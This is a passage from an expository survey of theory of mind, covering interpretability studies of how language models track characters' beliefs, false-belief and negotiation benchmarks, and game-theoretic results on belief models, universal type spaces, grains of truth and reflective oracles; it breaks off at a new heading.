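| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| "True for the character" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| "False in fact" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| "True for the character and false in fact" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Pushing activations along the direction in the last row doubled accuracy on false beliefs, while a random push of the same kind did nothing, so activations along this direction affect the answer. The second model that Zhu and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-7B, gives some reason for caution. The push raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 0.47 to 0.74 but lowered it on true ones from 0.73 to 0.63, and the proportion of stories with both versions right barely changed (0.37 to 0.38). The push may simply have made DeepSeek favour whichever answer differed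 from reality.

### Lookbacks

Zhu and colleagues showed that some activations matter, but not how a model works out who believes what. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced that process step by step. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, such as beer or coffee. The model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds. If that character did not see the container being filled, the right answer is "unknown".

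Prakash and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on two stories, copied some activations from one run into the other, and checked how the answer changed. Their main results are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and they also studied Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

They found that the models repeatedly use what they call a lookback, which works like a cloakroom ticket. An attendant tears a ticket in two, pins one half to the coat and gives the other half to its owner, who later uses it to get the coat back. In a lookback, the model puts one copy of a label next to some information it may need (the address) and carries another copy to a later token (the pointer). Attention matches the two copies and brings the information forward. To answer a question about a belief, the model goes through four steps:

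1. It labels each character, container and drink as first or second in the story.
2. It stores the labels for the character and container at the drink they go with, next to the drink's own label.
3. When the question names a character and a container, it takes their labels to the last token and looks back for the drink stored with the same labels. This gives it the drink's label, such as "second drink", but not the drink itself.
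4. It looks back again for the drink with that label and retrieves the word, such as "coffee".

The evidence for the third step comes from copying activations between two stories. In the first, Bob pours beer, then Carla pours coffee, and the question is what Carla believes her container holds. The answer is "coffee". In the second, Carla goes first and pours tea, so the answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token from the second run into the first. When they copied them after layer 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then those activations contained the word. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the activations at that stage mean "the first drink", because Carla's drink comes first in the second story, but beer comes first in the original.

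The model uses a third lookback if the text says that Carla can observe Bob. It forms a label at that sentence and later uses the label at the question tokens to retrieve information about Bob. Copying activations from a story in which one character can see the other changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. This worked at the sentence about who can see whom in layers 10 to 23, and at the question from layer 31. In the layers between, Prakash and colleagues had to patch both places together, as one would expect if the copies of the label in the two places have to match. They could not establish exactly what information the model retrieves about Bob.

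These experiments used only stories whose questions the model had answered correctly. Nearly all the stories had the same simple form, although Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in the more varied stories of BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's. The experiments are good evidence that large models can follow a systematic procedure instead of relying on superficial associations, but they do not show how often models follow it outside such stories.

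### What separates belief from reality

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked where a model keeps a belief separate from the facts. They used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", followed by a question about what Anna thinks or about the cup itself. They tested Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models, mostly with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

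They first looked for the part of the activations that controls which colour the model gives as Anna's belief. The part they found, which they call a slot, also controlled the answer about the real cup almost as strongly, with an effect 87% to 95% as large in the main results for the three families. So the slot holds a colour but doesn't determine whether that colour is Anna's belief or the truth.

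The choice between belief and reality happens later, at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues took part of the activations from a text about someone's belief about a different object, of a different colour, and inserted it at that point. In every case, a model that would have answered with the cup's real colour instead gave the colour that Anna believed it to be, not the colour from the other text. The inserted part, which they call a router, selects whose version of the facts the model reports. When they removed the router for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

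They also show how a probe can mislead. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the colour words identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality, but the part of those activations that controls the answer does not distinguish between the two.

Models fill the same slot when they have to infer a belief from what a character saw. If the text says that Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, the model infers that Carol thinks the cup is blue. Changing which painter Carol sees changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases. Steele and colleagues found that models with 7 billion parameters could make such inferences reliably, but models with 3 billion could not. The researchers take no position on whether what they found should be called "belief". Their texts came from a small set of templates.

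According to *Mechanist* (2026), attention heads for handling beliefs form gradually in Pythia-1B as it learns to predict text. The effect of switching these heads off changed during training along with the model's ability to distinguish beliefs. This supports the claim that a predictor can develop the components it needs without anyone building them in.

In all of these experiments, the content of the belief is a word in the text, such as "blue" or "coffee", and a lookback works by retrieving that word. If a story says only that Bob looked at the coin, the model has no "heads" or "tails" to retrieve as his belief. Models answered "unknown" in some of Prakash and colleagues' stories, but that meant the character did not know, whereas in Ann's case Bob knows and the reader does not. So these studies don't show what a model represents about a belief when the text doesn't state its content.

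### Passing the tests and failing small variations

Researchers had tested language models' theory of mind before they could trace any of this. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Michal Kosinski, for which an assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them from their training data. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children. These age comparisons depend heavily on the test. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) lists results by Kosinski that put the older GPT-3.5 at the level of a nine-year-old and GPT-4 at the level of a six- or seven-year-old.

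In 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that these successes could be fragile. In one well-known task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects it to contain chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original task, still answered that the person believed the bag contained chocolate. A model that has learned how such stories usually go would make this mistake.

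GPT-4 also had more trouble with some directions of inference than others. Zhu and colleagues list how often it got both versions of a BigToM story right: 97% when it had to infer a person's belief from what they saw, 79% when it had to predict what they would do, and 40% when it had to infer their belief from their action. People watching the food-truck animations also had to infer beliefs from actions.

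All these models are now old. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but recent results still vary greatly from test to test. *Jev-ToM* (2026) combines questions from several sources. The table shows the percentage that three of the models got right.

| Subject of the questions | Number of questions | GPT-3.5 (1106) | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
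|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to knowledge | 2,338 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 63.3 |
| Beliefs | 4,178 | 66.9 | 63.5 | 55.3 |
| Goals, desires and intentions | 1,309 | 74.4 | 76.2 | 69.0 |
| Social use of language | 383 | 82.5 | 84.9 | 89.9 |
| Applying mental states | 946 | 65.6 | 62.7 | 70.7 |

GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse on knowledge and belief than a version of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The scores alone don't show whether years of progress elsewhere have failed to help with these questions or whether something about the questions or the answer format lowers the scores. Luna answered 51.3% of the knowledge questions correctly in one set of 78 and 87.2% in another of 297, so a single overall figure for its theory of mind would mean little.

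*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan and carry out actions that would lead somebody to hold a particular belief, which requires using a model of that person's beliefs. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 did better than people, while other leading models of 2025 did worse. The published differences between models imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Haiku never succeeded.

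*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) discusses two requirements that the psychologists Quesque and Rossetti proposed in 2020 for a valid test of theory of mind. The test must require the subject to distinguish someone else's mental state from its own knowledge, and must rule out simpler explanations such as matching keywords. The second requirement is hard to meet with language models because their training data may contain many stories like those in the test.

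### A negotiation with a hidden answer

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) devised a test in which two agents, each run by a language model, negotiate a job offer or a contract with a supplier. They have to settle five issues, each with five options. Each agent has a private table of the points it gets for each option, and has to infer what is in the other's table, which it never sees.

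The issues differ in how the two sides' interests relate. Both sides want the same option on one issue, which Li and colleagues call compatible, and only need to notice this. On another, they want opposite things equally strongly. Two others each matter much more to one side than to the other, so both sides can gain by trading them, and the last matters little to either. Each agent also has a walk-away value, the lowest score at which it should accept a deal.

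Li and colleagues ran 160 negotiations across 40 scenarios, using models from two families. They told the agents to describe their priorities honestly in some negotiations and allowed them to mislead in others. The agents reached agreement 96.2% of the time, in about six turns on average, and the transcripts read like competent negotiations. Each scenario has only 3,125 possible deals, so Li and colleagues could check every one and compare the agents' deals with a random choice among those that both sides would accept.

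| Measure | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side could do better without the other doing worse | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Points lost, compared with the best joint result | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best option chosen on the compatible issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The agents recovered some of the available points, but they did no better than chance at finding the option they both wanted. They lost nearly as many points when instructed to be truthful, so dishonesty was not the main reason.

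Li and colleagues tested what the agents could infer about each other by giving a model each frozen transcript and one side's private table. They asked it for the partner's priorities, any compatible issues and the partner's walk-away value, then scored the answers against the partner's real table. The model identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It identified the compatible issue only 36.9% of the time, and its estimate of the walk-away value was off by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. Its stated confidence was almost the same when it was right about the top priority (0.54) as when it was wrong (0.52).

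Next they tested whether the model confused the partner's preferences with its own. They showed the same transcripts to a reader that had not taken part but had its own private table, and changed only this table. The reader identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched the partner's, and 51.6% of the time when its table was opposed to the partner's. A reader that relied only on the partner's words and offers should have given the same answers in both cases. This reader apparently filled the gaps in the evidence with its own preferences, whereas the game-playing agents that used their own networks to infer another player's goal replaced their own goal first.

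The reader was right 53.8% of the time with an ordinary table, about as often as with an opposed one. Li and colleagues had built the scenarios so that the two sides never shared a top priority, so guessing from one's own preferences does not help. In tests where everyone wants similar things, a model that guesses this way would look much better at understanding others than it is.

Other irrelevant changes had less effect. Rewriting the partner's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy on the top priority by 5.3 percentage points. Describing the partner as senior or junior did not change that accuracy, although the reader predicted that a senior partner would hold out for a slightly better deal.

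Li and colleagues also asked the agent what its partner believed about the agent's own priorities. The agent's answer matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, even though that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that the agents track the conversation, which both can read, much better than they track the preferences behind it. But the agent may have predicted the partner's answer well partly because a single model, reading the same transcript, answered all of these questions for both sides.

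Relying on a single reader is also the study's main weakness overall. Li and colleagues do not name the models, so it is hard to tell which current systems the results apply to, and a model's reports about its partner may differ from whatever guided its offers. The evidence of poor deals does not depend on these reports, however. The two results seem only loosely connected. The half of the negotiations with more accurate partner models reached the best option on the compatible issue in 26.7% of deals, compared with 18.8% for the other half.

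### Deciding to model a mind

Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that most tests skip half of what theory of mind involves. An agent first has to decide whether to model anyone's mind at all, and how many levels of belief about belief to include. Then it has to work out what the others believe. It can fail at the first step by ignoring a mind that matters or modelling one unnecessarily, and at the second by reasoning badly. When a model answers wrongly, its score doesn't show which of these errors it made.

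A question such as "Where will Sally look for the marble?" names the person whose mind matters, so the model doesn't have to take that first step itself. Wagner and colleagues argue that only a logic problem remains. They tested this with two sets of difficult false-belief questions, HiToM and FANToM, by asking models how many levels of belief each question involved. GPT-4o was almost always right and GPT-4o-mini did well, while GPT-3.5-turbo struggled. So for the better models, the difficulty of these tests lay in the reasoning.

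The check shows only that the questions reveal the required depth, not that models fail to consider other minds unprompted. *Mind or Message?* offers some indirect evidence of such a failure. When Li and colleagues asked about compatible issues, the model found the right one 36.9% of the time, but the agents chose the best option on it in only 23.4% of deals. The agents may have failed to use a model of the partner that they could have produced if asked. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the model answering the questions had the whole transcript, while the agents had to act before the conversation was over.

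Wagner and colleagues note that modelling another mind takes people time and effort, that cooperation often works well without it, and that too much of it can lead someone to suspect harm where there is none. They recommend interactive tests in which a language model must judge for itself how much modelling it needs. Some prompts remove this choice even from interactive tests. In *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), for example, agents exchange private information, but in one version they are told to consider what every other agent knows, wants and thinks before they act.

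### Tests in which the other party knows more

Most story tests, like the original false-belief task, cover only targets who know less than the model, so they cannot test egocentric ignorance. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023) describes someone solving such a task as having "spectatorsight".

Few tests reverse this, and most that do are games. In *Mind or Message?*, the partner knows its own priorities and the model does not. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) discusses several other examples. In Mafia, players try to work out one another's secret roles, and a tool called MafiaScope prompts the model after every public statement to say what roles it thinks the others have. In poker, each player knows its own cards, and one study found that models adapted to particular opponents only if they had a memory that carried over between hands. *Confident at the moment of action*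 adds a game in which a player secretly chooses which of its pieces is royal and can change its choice later, so the opponent has to keep working out which piece it is.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) uses a simpler design. Two players, a tailor and a surgeon, each choose one of the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and win only if they choose the same one. If each knows who the other is, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both. In another version, the tailor knows that the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows only that the partner knows this. The surgeon can reason that the partner will pick a word that suits surgeons, and choose "scalpel". The tailor knows that the surgeon doesn't know who the partner is, and can follow the same reasoning to choose "scalpel" too. The two can therefore coordinate even though the surgeon never finds out who the partner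 is.

*EnactToM* (2026) gives agents in a simulated building different knowledge by restricting which rooms each can enter and what each can observe. One agent may need a fact that only an agent in another room could have seen.

Even these tests usually don't check whether a model can notice for itself that another agent knows something it doesn't. The rules of poker make it obvious that opponents know their own cards, and the instructions in *Beyond Sally-Anne* tell the surgeon that the partner knows something the surgeon does not, so the model only has to reason from that fact. Noticing it also requires a model to recognise the limits of its own knowledge, and the title of *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) suggests that models have particular trouble representing their own mental states. A more demanding test would give a model a task that depends on a missing fact,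 mention in passing that a colleague could have learned it, and see whether the model asks the colleague, asks somebody else or makes up an answer.

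## Whether any language can express every belief

Ann cannot represent Bob as believing that the coin is a doubled die, because she lacks the concept. She could learn it, along with every other concept he has. But Bob also has beliefs about Ann, including beliefs about how she pictures him, and new vocabulary does not always let her represent these. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, proved that if two agents reason about each other in a rich enough language, it contains a statement that could be true of one agent but that the other could never hold as their exact belief. Other researchers have built models that can represent every belief of a certain kind, and idealised agents that learn to predict one another, but each of these gives up something the theorem requires.

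### Believing and assuming

Brandenburger and Keisler's belief model has a set of states for Ann and another for Bob. Each of Ann's states specifies which of Bob's states she considers possible when she is in it, and each of Bob's does the same for hers. Both agents always consider at least one state possible, and each has at least one state in which they rule something out. Two definitions follow:

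- Ann believes a statement about Bob if it is true in all the Bob states she considers possible.
- She assumes it if, in addition, it is false in all the Bob states she rules out.

Suppose Bob is in one of three states: he looked at the coin and saw heads, he looked and saw tails, or he did not look. If Ann rules out only that he did not look, she assumes that he looked. She also believes that he either looked or didn't, but she does not assume this, because it is true even in the state she has ruled out. An agent's assumption is therefore their strongest belief about the other agent, and all their other beliefs about that agent follow from it.

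A belief model of two agents, Ann and Bob, is complete for a language if each agent can assume every statement in the language that could be true of the other. That is, if a statement is true in at least one of Bob's states, Ann must have a state in which she assumes it, and the same must hold with their roles swapped. A statement for which this fails is a hole in the model.

If the language could pick out every set of states, there would have to be holes, because there are more sets than states. If Bob has three states, they form seven non-empty sets, so Ann needs at least seven states to assume each of them. Bob then needs at least 127 states to assume every non-empty set of Ann's, and so on. The same problem arises in infinite models, because even an infinite set has more subsets than members.

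No ordinary language can pick out every set of states. A language with a finite or countable vocabulary has only as many statements as there are whole numbers. An infinite model can have that many states, and it then has more sets of states than the language has statements. Brandenburger and Keisler show that complete models exist for some languages of this kind, provided the statements do not mention what anyone considers possible. Proving that holes remain when the statements do mention this requires a different argument.

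### The paradox

Consider this sentence:

Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Write W for "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". The sentence then means that Ann believes that W is what Bob assumes. Either answer to whether W is true leads to a contradiction:

- Suppose W is true. Ann thinks that Bob assumes W, so in her view his assumption is right. She therefore does not believe that it is wrong, which makes W false.
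- Suppose W is false. Ann thinks that Bob assumes W, so in her view his assumption is wrong. That is what W states, so W is true.

Ann therefore cannot have this belief. The informal argument relies on her knowing her own beliefs, but the formal proof uses only what each agent considers possible about the other. It replaces W with a statement D about Ann's state. D is true in one of Ann's states, x, if every Bob state that she considers possible in x rules out x. In symbols, where P(x, y) means that x considers y possible:

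D(x): for every y, if P(x, y), then not P(y, x).

Now suppose that in some state x Ann believes that Bob assumes D.

- If D is true in x, take any Bob state y that she considers possible. In y, Bob assumes D, so he considers possible every state in which D is true, including x. But because D is true in x, y must rule x out.
- If D is false in x, Ann considers possible some Bob state y that considers x possible. In y, Bob assumes D, so he considers possible only states in which D is true. D must then be true in x after all.

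Every belief model therefore has a hole. If D is true in some Ann state but Bob can't assume it, the hole is at D. If he can assume it, the hole is at "Bob assumes D", which is true in one of his states but which Ann can't assume or even believe. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that if D is true in none of Ann's states, there must be a hole at a simpler statement, such as "Bob rules nothing out" or "Ann believes that Bob rules nothing out".

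Their theorem is that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language. This language can express "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", and can describe which states consider which others possible. Adding words does not remove the problem, because the theorem holds for a vocabulary of any size. A hole therefore differs from Ann's trouble with the doubled die, where she lacks a word. With a hole, she can formulate "Bob assumes D" and see that it might be true, but no state of hers has it as its content.

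The statements in the proof don't resemble anything Ann needs to know about a coin, so a hole may not matter much to an ordinary modeller. It matters more to game theorists, who use complete models to justify some of their predictions, including those from backward induction, in which players work out what to do now by reasoning back from the end of the game. Brandenburger and Keisler point out that game theorists can describe players' beliefs in first-order logic, so it is natural to let the players use it too. If the players can use it, the model must be incomplete.

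### One-person paradoxes

Similar trouble can arise with only one agent if her language can name its own sentences, as Haas's system of quotation could. Let S be the sentence "Ann does not know S". If Ann knew S, it would be true, because only true sentences can be known, and so she would not know it. She therefore does not know S. This is what S states, so we have proved S. If Ann can follow the proof, she knows S, which is a contradiction.

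Beliefs can be false, unlike knowledge, but they lead to a similar problem. Let R be the sentence "Ann does not believe R", and suppose that Ann is always right about whether she believes a given sentence. If she believes R, she also believes that she believes R, which contradicts R, so her beliefs are inconsistent. If she does not believe R, she believes that she does not, and so she believes R after all. An agent whose language contains this sentence therefore cannot be both consistent and always right about what she believes.

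Richard Montague proved in 1963 that treating necessity as a property of sentences leads to contradictions of this kind, and Richmond Thomason extended the argument to belief in 1980. One response is to use a modal operator, which attaches to a sentence without naming it, so that a sentence cannot easily refer to itself. The two-person paradox still arises, however. Brandenburger and Keisler also prove their theorem in a modal logic with operators for believing and assuming and a basic proposition for D. The circularity there comes through the other agent's beliefs, so no sentence has to name itself.

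### Models with room for every belief

Brandenburger and Keisler also found several ways to avoid holes by asking for less.

| Change to the requirement | What the agents can do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Believing replaces assuming | Believe any statement that could be true of the other | The statement need not be their strongest belief |
| Only Ann's side must be complete | Ann can assume any statement that could be true of Bob | Bob need not be able to do the same for Ann |
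| The language has no negation | Assume any statement in the language that could be true of the other | The language cannot express D |

The proof shows why replacing "assumes" with "believes" is enough to avoid the contradiction. If Bob only believed D, he could rule out some states in which D is true, so the case where D is true of Ann would not be contradictory. But Brandenburger and Keisler establish this result with a strange model. In each of her states, Ann considers exactly one Bob state possible, so she is always certain of everything about him and never wonders, for example, whether he saw heads or tails. For any statement that could be true of Bob, there is a state in which Ann is certain of a Bob state that makes it true.

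The language without negation allows such uncertainty. It still has "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes". It cannot express D, but it can express the opposite of D, which is that Ann considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers her own state possible.

To build complete models for this language, Brandenburger and Keisler let agents assume only compact sets of states. Roughly, a compact set includes its own boundary. Suppose Bob secretly picks a number from 0 to 1. In such a model, Ann can assume that it is at least one half, but not that it is more than one half, because that set leaves out its boundary point. She can still believe that it is more than one half, for instance by assuming that it is at least 0.6. Like "more than one half", D cannot be any agent's exact belief.

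### Universal type spaces

The same question arises for probabilities with Harsanyi's types, which summarise a player's beliefs about others. The four numbers in the two-firm example generate only a few of the possible chains of beliefs about beliefs. In *Epistemic Game Theory*, Siniscalchi (2007) explains how game theorists built a single space of types that generates all of them.

Ann's beliefs can be built up in levels from a fixed list of basic facts, such as how the coin landed. Her first-order belief is a probability for each fact. Her second-order belief is a probability for each combination of a fact and a first-order belief Bob might hold, and so on.

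A model of an agent's beliefs has to include the probabilities she gives to combinations of facts and other agents' beliefs. Suppose Ann gives probability 0.5 to heads, and also 0.5 to Bob being certain of heads and 0.5 to his being certain of tails. We can't tell from these numbers whether she thinks he has seen the coin. If she thinks he has, she gives 0.5 to "heads, and Bob is certain of heads" and 0.5 to "tails, and Bob is certain of tails". If she thinks he is only guessing, but with complete confidence, she gives 0.25 to each of the four combinations. Siniscalchi gives a similar reason from game theory, which is that to believe an opponent is rational, a player has to match each action the opponent might take with beliefs that would justify it.

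Such a sequence describes a possible mind only if its levels agree. For example, Ann's first- and second-order beliefs both contain a probability for heads, and the two must be equal. A sequence is coherent if all its levels agree in this way. Brandenburger and Dekel proved in 1993 that each coherent sequence corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over the basic facts and Bob's sequences, and that every such distribution corresponds to a coherent sequence. Ann's beliefs at all finite levels therefore fully specify what she thinks of Bob's beliefs.

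The universal type space consists of only the coherent sequences in which each agent is certain that the other is coherent, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. It contains a copy of every other type space built on the same facts. Mertens and Zamir had built a universal space in 1985 under somewhat different mathematical assumptions, and Heifetz and Samet later built a comparable one without assumptions about which beliefs are close to one another.

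These spaces include beliefs about the modeller at every depth. They do not contradict the impossibility theorem, because they are complete in a different sense. Every probability distribution over the other agent's types belongs to some type, but a distribution assigns probabilities only to measurable sets. A set that can be described need not be the exact belief of any type. According to Brandenburger and Keisler, Martin Meier proved that, for one broad kind of probability, no space contains all others if every set must have a probability.

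Whether one model can contain all the others does not depend on whether beliefs are probabilities. Siniscalchi reports that no such model exists for the kind of knowledge model used for the coin. But Mariotti, Meier and Piccione built such a model, a universal space, for beliefs without probabilities by restricting which sets of possibilities an agent can have in mind.

A universal type space also leaves two gaps for Ann. The first is that it is universal only relative to its list of basic facts, so if the list omits doubled dies, no type has a belief about them. The second is that there are more types than sentences. Even Bob's probability for heads could be any real number from 0 to 1, and a language with a countable vocabulary has too few expressions to name them all. So the space can contain every belief of its kind, but no ordinary language can state each one. Ann can still refer to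 "whatever probability Bob gives to heads", as with Mary's telephone number.

### Learning about someone who is learning about you

A modeller also has to learn which type it faces. Its predictions become accurate in the long run if its prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the target's actual behaviour. This condition is easy to meet if the target follows one of a few known rules. But if Bob is also a Bayesian modeller, his behaviour depends on his prior over Ann's behaviour, and that prior must give positive probability to her best reply to her beliefs about him.

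*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1993 result by Kalai and Lehrer about players who repeat a game forever, see one another's moves, know their own payoffs and always choose the best reply to their beliefs. If each player's prior has a grain of truth, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. The players need not know one another's payoffs or expect one another to be rational.

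Lists of strategies for which the condition holds are difficult to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The example uses a list of policies, which are rules for choosing actions from what has happened so far. Each policy is to cooperate until a certain round or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The policies differ only in the round, which may never come. If Ann expects Bob to follow one of these policies, her best reply is to cooperate until she thinks he is about to defect, and then defect forever. That policy is also on the list, so Bob can have a grain of truth about her.

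The list could also include tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Ann may then find it worthwhile to try cooperating again after defecting, in case Bob's policy is forgiving. No policy on the list defects first and cooperates later, so her best reply may be missing from it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing policy can lead to an endless series of further additions. When Bob adds Ann's policy to the list of policies he thinks she might follow, his beliefs change, and so may his best reply. If it does, Ann has to add his new policy to her list, which may change her best reply again. They need a list that already contains the best replies to every reasonable prior over that list.

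Even the list of all computable policies is not large enough. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show one side of a penny. Ann wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. Whatever program Ann uses to predict Bob, Bob could use one that runs hers and then does the opposite of what it predicts. So no computable method can learn to predict every computable opponent. To average over all programs, Ann would also have to deal with those that run forever without choosing a move, and no program can identify all of these. Her best reply may then be uncomputable, and Bob will have ruled it out if he considers only computable policies.

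### Nachbar's objection

John Nachbar proved that the difficulty goes beyond computability. As Wyeth and colleagues present his result, no list of policies for repeated games such as matching pennies can meet all four of these conditions:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other.
- Caution and symmetry: if a policy is on the list, so are simple variations on it, such as the same policy with the actions renamed.
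- Purity: for every policy on the list that randomises, there is a policy on the list that doesn't, and that only ever takes actions to which the random one gives at least some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each player has a policy on the list that is close to a best reply.

Policies that never randomise cause a problem in matching pennies. Ann can win every round if she predicts Bob's moves correctly, and Bob can do the same if he predicts hers. They cannot both win, so at least one of them must be failing either to predict the other's moves or to use the prediction.

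Dean Foster and Peyton Young made a related objection. A rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected value. Adding a small random amount to each payoff makes the probability of a tie zero, so the players almost certainly do not randomise and the same problem arises.

### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposed a way for agents to reason about one another without simulating one another forever. An oracle is a hypothetical device that programs can consult while they run. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a number p, and indicates whether the program's probability of outputting 1 on that input is above or below p. The program may itself consult the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

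This exception matters, for example, when a program queries the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

| Oracle's answer | What the program outputs | Is the answer allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| always "above" | always 0 | no, the probability of 1 is zero |
| always "below" | always 1 | no, the probability of 1 is one |
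| "above" half the time, "below" half the time | 1 half the time | yes, the probability is exactly one half |

The program is in effect playing matching pennies against the oracle, and the only consistent outcome is for both to randomise equally. If a program may run forever, the oracle acts as though the missing probability were divided between the possible outputs, so it cannot reveal whether a program will ever stop.

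Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to build a list that contains its own best replies. It consists of every policy that a program can carry out with access to the oracle and to random numbers, so it includes all computable policies. Two further facts make it work:

- A Bayesian average over the list is something that a program with the oracle can compute. Ann's predictions therefore need no more power than the policies she is predicting.
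- So is a best reply. Suppose values range from 0 to 1, and Ann expects 0.7 from showing heads and 0.4 from showing tails. She constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65 and asks whether this is above one half. It is, so she shows heads. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly one half, and the oracle may randomise for her.

According to Wyeth and colleagues, this solution gives up Nachbar's purity condition. The list of policies includes one that, in round t, uses the oracle to act against the t-th program in a list of all programs. Any policy that never randomises eventually chooses an action to which this one gives zero probability. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either, because it requires payoffs that can shift by any real number, whereas everything in this theory comes from a countable list of programs. The oracle can also adjust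 the players' beliefs just enough to produce exact ties.

According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They provide a solution and show that the players need not know that the others are Bayesian.

### What a grain of truth does not teach

Leike and colleagues found that Bayesian agents who do not know the game can keep playing poorly even with a grain of truth. In their example, one player of matching pennies repeats "heads, heads, tails" and the other always shows heads. The first player wins when the coins match, which happens in two rounds out of three. Both could do better, but each starts out almost certain that departing from its routine would mean earning nothing ever again, so neither tries anything else or discovers that this belief is false.

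Thompson sampling avoids this. From time to time the agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as though it were true, which leads it to explore. Leike and colleagues proved that agents using this method over their class of environments become increasingly likely to play close to a best reply in any computable game, even if they don't know the game at first.

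These agents learn to predict what happens, but usually not what the others would have done in situations that never arose. Ann may therefore predict Bob's moves accurately and still be wrong about how he would respond if she surprised him.

Equilibrium does not imply cooperation either. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that two such agents may end up defecting forever in the prisoner's dilemma, since this is also a Nash equilibrium.

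### Theory of mind of infinite order

Meulemans and colleagues go further by making the agent predict itself. In the earlier theory, an agent has beliefs about its environment, which may include other agents, but treats its own policy as separate. Their agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, and it predicts its own actions and what it will observe. Each hypothesis is a program for a universe, and shorter programs start with higher probabilities.

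A program that describes two similar agents can be shorter than one that describes two unrelated agents, because it can reuse much of the description. An agent that considers shorter programs more likely therefore expects from the start that others may resemble it, and treats its own choices as evidence about theirs. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium in this game, so Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium for agents that reason this way.

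They also have to solve the grain-of-truth problem for whole universes. As an alternative to reflective oracles, they construct a Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can assign consistent probabilities to universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that one exists, and conclude from this that their idealised agents have "infinite-order theory of mind".

Under this claim, a finite description specifies every level of "she thinks that he thinks" at once, as Harsanyi's types do, so an agent does not have to work through infinitely many levels. When both agents' predictions are accurate, Ann's forecast of Bob already reflects his forecast of her, and his reflects hers, at every depth.

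It is still mainly a claim about prediction. A hypothesis that covers Bob and his doubled die is a program that reproduces what he does, including anything he does because of that belief. Since the hypotheses include all computable universes, Ann would not need the concept in advance. But nothing in the program has to be labelled as Bob's belief, and she might be unable to find it there or put it into words. Reproducing what Bob does requires much less than being able to state, or to assume, everything he believes.

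### What a computer could do

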